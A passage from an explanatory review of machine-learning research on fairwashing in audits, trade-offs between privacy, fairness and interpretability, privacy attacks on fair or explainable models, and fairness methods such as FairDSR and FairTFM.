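They call this cherry-picking and conclude that auditors can rarely detect it. Counterfactual explanations also vary for innocent reasons, such as the choice of method or a random starting point, and in the experiments this variation was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking. Even full access to the procedure didn't make detection reliable. FRAUD-Detect wouldn't help either, because it needs a surrogate that the auditor can query about many people. Hinns and colleagues recommend putting less effort into detection and more into standard, reproducible procedures that give companies less freedom to choose explanations.

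An auditor could instead ignore explanations and test the model's decisions, but this also has limits. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) consider a company that passes an audit and then deploys a different model, which gives the same answers only in the cases that the auditor checked. They calculate how much unfairness could increase in the worst case. For a bank that approves 600 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, that increase would be at least 0.65 after an audit of 200 people. This assumes the company can use any model, and the increases were smaller in their experiments with ordinary models. Larger audits reduced the possible increase but did not eliminate it.

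Auditors may do better with information the company doesn't control. Verma and colleagues cite earlier research in which an auditor's private knowledge limited manipulation under certain conditions, while knowledge that the company shared did not. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes using outside data, even if the data are imperfect.

The term fairwashing has since spread to audits of language models, which may not involve a surrogate. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) analyses when a single dishonest participant can make an unfair model pass an audit, and concludes that this is easier when the model is closer to being fair.

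## Conflicts between privacy, fairness and explanation

Aïvodji's three main subjects are privacy, fairness and explanation, and improving one often makes another worse. *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025) surveys the research on how they affect one another. The conflicts arise because people also want accurate models. A model that gives everyone the same answer would treat groups equally, be easy to understand and reveal nothing about the data behind it, but it would be useless.

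### How the three aims interact

Interpretability, or how well people can understand a model, helps fairness because it makes bias easier to spot and debate. But a simple model can be less fair. Suppose a bank approves only applicants who have spent the past five years in one job. This excludes many women who took time off to raise children but always repaid their loans. Adding a rule about repayment history would make the model fairer and more accurate, but also more complex. The survey cites a proof that for almost any simplification that ignores group membership, some more complex model is both fairer and more accurate. This doesn't mean that complex models are generally fairer. In experiments, the trade-off depended on the data and the learning method.

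The survey uses the Apple Card as an example of the conflict between fairness and privacy. In 2019, users and journalists raised concerns that its algorithm gave women lower credit limits than men with similar or better finances. The algorithm didn't use gender, a choice meant to protect privacy and promote fairness, but leaving it out didn't rule out bias and made any bias harder to check and correct.

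Interpretability and privacy conflict most directly when an explanation consists of real people's records. Some methods explain a decision by showing the training examples that influenced it most. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the survey, reports that an attacker who kept asking for such explanations could recover most of some training sets. Adding noise protects the records but makes the explanations less accurate. Interpretability and privacy can also support each other, since developers who understand a model may notice that it has memorized its data.

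### Differential privacy and fairness

Differential privacy is a guarantee, usually obtained by adding noise, that one person's data changes a computation's output very little. In its strictest form, it requires this for every possible result:

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of a result by at most about 11%, for example from 10% to 11.1%.

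No useful learning program can satisfy this condition and also guarantee that its models are always fair. Suppose someone turns one dataset into another by changing one record at a time. Each change can reduce the probability of producing a particular model only by a limited factor, so that probability never reaches zero. The program can therefore produce the same models from either dataset. But a model that is fair on one dataset may be unfair on another. The program can meet both requirements only by producing models that are fair on every dataset, and such models give everyone the same answer.

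A program can still guarantee approximate fairness with high probability. Ferry and colleagues also cite a proof that the loss of fairness due to privacy shrinks as the training set grows.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether private training makes models less fair. Developers often train neural networks privately by limiting how much each record can influence the model and then adding noise. In several studies, this reduced accuracy most for small or disadvantaged groups, such as darker-skinned people in face recognition. A later study found that carefully tuned private models were often about as fair as ordinary ones, or slightly fairer. These studies used different measures of fairness, which may explain part of the disagreement.

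### What a fairness guarantee reveals

Developers often use sensitive attributes, such as gender or race, to make a model fair during training but leave them out of the finished model, as FairCORELS does. In *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022), Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues showed that the finished model can still help an attacker work out these attributes.

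Suppose a bank's model was trained on four people, and an attacker knows which of them it approves. The attacker also knows that the group includes both men and women, and that the model approves men and women at exactly the same rate. It approves two of the four, so the rate must be 50% for each gender. There must be one approved man, one refused man, one approved woman and one refused woman. This leaves four ways to assign the genders, compared with 14 if the attacker didn't know that the model was fair.

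The attacker starts by guessing each person's gender from their other data:

| Person | Model's decision | First guess | Confidence | Corrected guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alex | Approved | Man | 95% | Man |
| Billie | Approved | Man | 55% | Woman |
| Charlie | Refused | Man | 80% | Man |
| Dana | Refused | Woman | 90% | Woman |

The first guess can't be right, because it would mean the model approved two of three men and no women. Changing the guess for either Alex or Billie would make the approval rates equal. The method changes the guess for Billie, because the attacker was less sure about it. The method could be wrong, but it will be right more often than not if the confidence scores are good.

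Real models are only approximately fair and learn from thousands of people, so the fairness guarantee narrows the possibilities much less. Ferry and colleagues tested the method on three US census datasets. These are the shares of people whose attribute the attacker guessed correctly when the models satisfied demographic parity almost exactly:

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | First guess | Corrected guess | Corrected without being told the fairness rule |
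| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | Gender | 81.4% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Age (youngest quarter or not) | 86.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| ACSIncome | Race (white or not) | 71.5% | 76.4% | 75.4% |

On Adult Income, the correction identified the gender of about 660 more people out of roughly 15,000. The gains were below one percentage point for equal opportunity, a fairness measure that compares only people who should have received a favourable answer. These people were a minority in the data, and the measure provides no information about the rest.

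The last column shows that keeping the fairness rule secret hardly helps, because the attacker can estimate it from other data. Ferry and colleagues argue, but didn't test, that differential privacy wouldn't stop the correction either. Differential privacy hides individuals but preserves overall patterns, and the correction uses only group totals. Encrypting the sensitive attributes during training, an approach similar to Aïvodji's ridesharing protocols, would protect the attributes but wouldn't stop the finished model from revealing information about them.

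However, the attacker in these tests already knew everyone's other attributes, the correct answers and the model's decisions. The attacker also had an equally large set of similar records that included the sensitive attribute. This could describe someone who obtained a training set with the gender column removed, but not an ordinary customer.

### What readable models reveal

A readable model can also reveal information about its training data. Suppose a published rule list shows that its first rule applied to 40 people in the data and its second to 25. Those 25 people must have met the second rule's conditions but not all of the first rule's. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) measures how much such clues reduce an attacker's uncertainty about the records.

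The effect varied widely between people. With the largest rule lists tested on Adult Income, the attacker's uncertainty fell by less than 5% for the least exposed people and by more than 40% for the most exposed. People tend to be more exposed when a model checks many conditions before classifying them.

The researchers also compared the best possible models of a given size with models built one step at a time. At the same accuracy, the best possible models always revealed less, because they contained fewer unnecessary conditions. An exhaustive search like that of CORELS may therefore help privacy as well as accuracy. The researchers calculated these figures assuming that the attacker sees how many people each rule covers and has no other information about them.

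### What counterfactual explanations reveal

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs showed in 2020 that attackers can use counterfactual explanations, which describe what would change a decision, to copy a model more accurately and with fewer queries. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the privacy risk these explanations pose to the people in the training data.

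An attacker uses membership inference to find out whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, anyone whose record is in the Compas dataset has been through the criminal justice system in Broward County, Florida.

Earlier attacks of this kind on counterfactuals had to query the model, so a company could limit them by restricting queries per user. Babaei and colleagues' attacker collects explanations given to other people and never queries the model. The researchers treat these explanations like synthetic data, which are artificial records made to resemble real ones. If many explanations lie unusually close to a person's record, that record is more likely to have been in the training data. The attack combines six existing methods for detecting this. The attacker also needs the person's record and a few hundred others from the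 same population.

Babaei and colleagues tested four ways of producing counterfactuals:

- **NICE** finds the most similar training record that got the other decision. It then copies values from it into the applicant's record until the decision changes.
- **DiCE k-d tree** returns an actual training record. The researchers included it as a check, since it plainly reveals private data.
- **DiCE gradient** gradually changes the applicant's own data and aims for several different suggestions.
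- **SCFE** also changes the applicant's data gradually, but treats every attribute as a number.

The table shows the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random person from the training data than to a random outsider. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect attack 1.

| Dataset | Records | NICE | DiCE k-d tree | DiCE gradient | SCFE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compas (reoffending) | 6,172 | 0.615 | 0.624 | 0.602 | 0.694 |
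| Heloc (home-equity credit) | 10,000 | 0.515 | 0.534 | 0.491 | 0.495 |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | 0.514 | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| ACS Income | 199,665 | 0.511 | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.513 |

The attack had clear success only on Compas, the smallest dataset. At best, it identified 34% of the people in the Compas training data while wrongly flagging 10% of those outside it. On the two largest datasets, it did little better than guessing. In 15 of the 16 combinations, it still outperformed an earlier attack that could query the model, but that attack was often no better than guessing.

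Babaei and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals closer to real records are more vulnerable. The results for Heloc support this, but SCFE, which doesn't copy training records, had the highest score on Compas. Dataset size seems to matter more, perhaps because models memorize small datasets more easily.

The weak results on large datasets don't show that the explanations are safe, because a better attack could reveal more, as Babaei and colleagues also warn. DiCE k-d tree reveals real training records, yet the combined attack scored only 0.509 against it on Adult Income. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined attack found 3.1% of the people in the training data, while one of its six methods, which measures the distance to the nearest counterfactual, found 8.2% on its own.

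They suggest two defences but tested neither. A company could generate counterfactuals with differential privacy, or give everyone the same few typical examples. Shared examples would be less useful to applicants, who want to know what to change in their own case. Limiting queries per user wouldn't stop an attacker who collects explanations from many people, though collecting them takes some effort. The attack worked best with 500 to 1,000 counterfactuals for the small datasets and 5,000 to 10,000 for the large ones.

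### Fairness when group labels are missing

Organisations that lack group labels such as gender or ethnicity often predict them with a second model, trained on other data that include them. The main model can then become fairer, but it usually loses more accuracy than it would with the true labels.

Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, reduced this loss by taking into account how certain each predicted label is. Their method, FairDSR, has two stages:

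1. A neural network predicts each person's group many times, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time. If the predictions vary a lot, the label is uncertain.
2. The main model learns from the data under a fairness requirement that applies only to people whose predicted labels are fairly certain.

The idea is that a model without access to gender can discriminate only through other attributes that reveal it. If a person's job, hours and education reveal little about their gender, the model can't easily treat them differently because of it. Including such people in the fairness requirement reduces accuracy and does little to improve fairness.

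On five datasets, FairDSR balanced fairness and accuracy better than training with ordinary predicted labels and, in most tests, better than training with the true labels. This may be because the true labels also force the model to adjust its decisions about people it was unlikely to discriminate against. The method needs a second dataset that includes the sensitive attribute and describes people in the same way. The researchers also treated the attribute as having only two groups.

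FairDSR also reduces privacy. Its first stage trains a model on other people's records to predict a missing sensitive attribute, much as the attacker did in the 2022 study. An organisation that uses FairDSR to avoid discrimination ends up with a guess about the gender or ethnicity of each person, including those who chose not to disclose it.

Kenfack and his co-authors have since turned to tabular foundation models, which are large models trained in advance to make predictions about tables of data. A user gives the model example rows with known answers, and it predicts the answers for new rows without further training. Methods that add a fairness requirement during training therefore don't suit this setup, but the user can still choose or alter the examples.

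*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) tested three ways of making in-context learning fairer on the models TabPFNv2, TabICL and TabDPT. The first removes correlations between the sensitive attribute and the other data, and the second selects equal numbers of examples from each group. The third gives priority to examples of people whose group is hard to predict. It builds on another finding of the FairDSR study, that models trained only on data from such people tended to be fairer even without a fairness requirement.

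In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) built the fairness correction into the model's original training, so users don't have to select examples to make predictions fairer. Their method, FairTFM, trains the model on artificial fairness problems and penalizes it for storing information that reveals a person's group. Because the problems are artificial, the method needs few real sensitive attributes. It consistently improved fairness on 132 tasks and remained competitive in accuracy.

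### Privacy and collective action

People sometimes coordinate changes to their own data to influence a model. For example, fans of a little-known musician could all add her songs to their playlists so that a streaming service recommends her more often. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), by Aïvodji, Elliot Creager and others, studies such campaigns when the company trains its model with differential privacy.

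Differential privacy makes these campaigns harder because it limits the influence of each person's data, whatever their reason for changing it. Under the strict definition, a group of k people can raise the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, this limit is about 1.1 for one person, 2.7 for ten people and 148 for fifty. At ε = 0.01, it is only 1.6 for fifty people. A real campaign may have much less influence than these limits allow.

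A large group can therefore still have an effect when a small one can't. The company chooses ε, and when it protects each user more strongly, it also raises the number of people a campaign needs.
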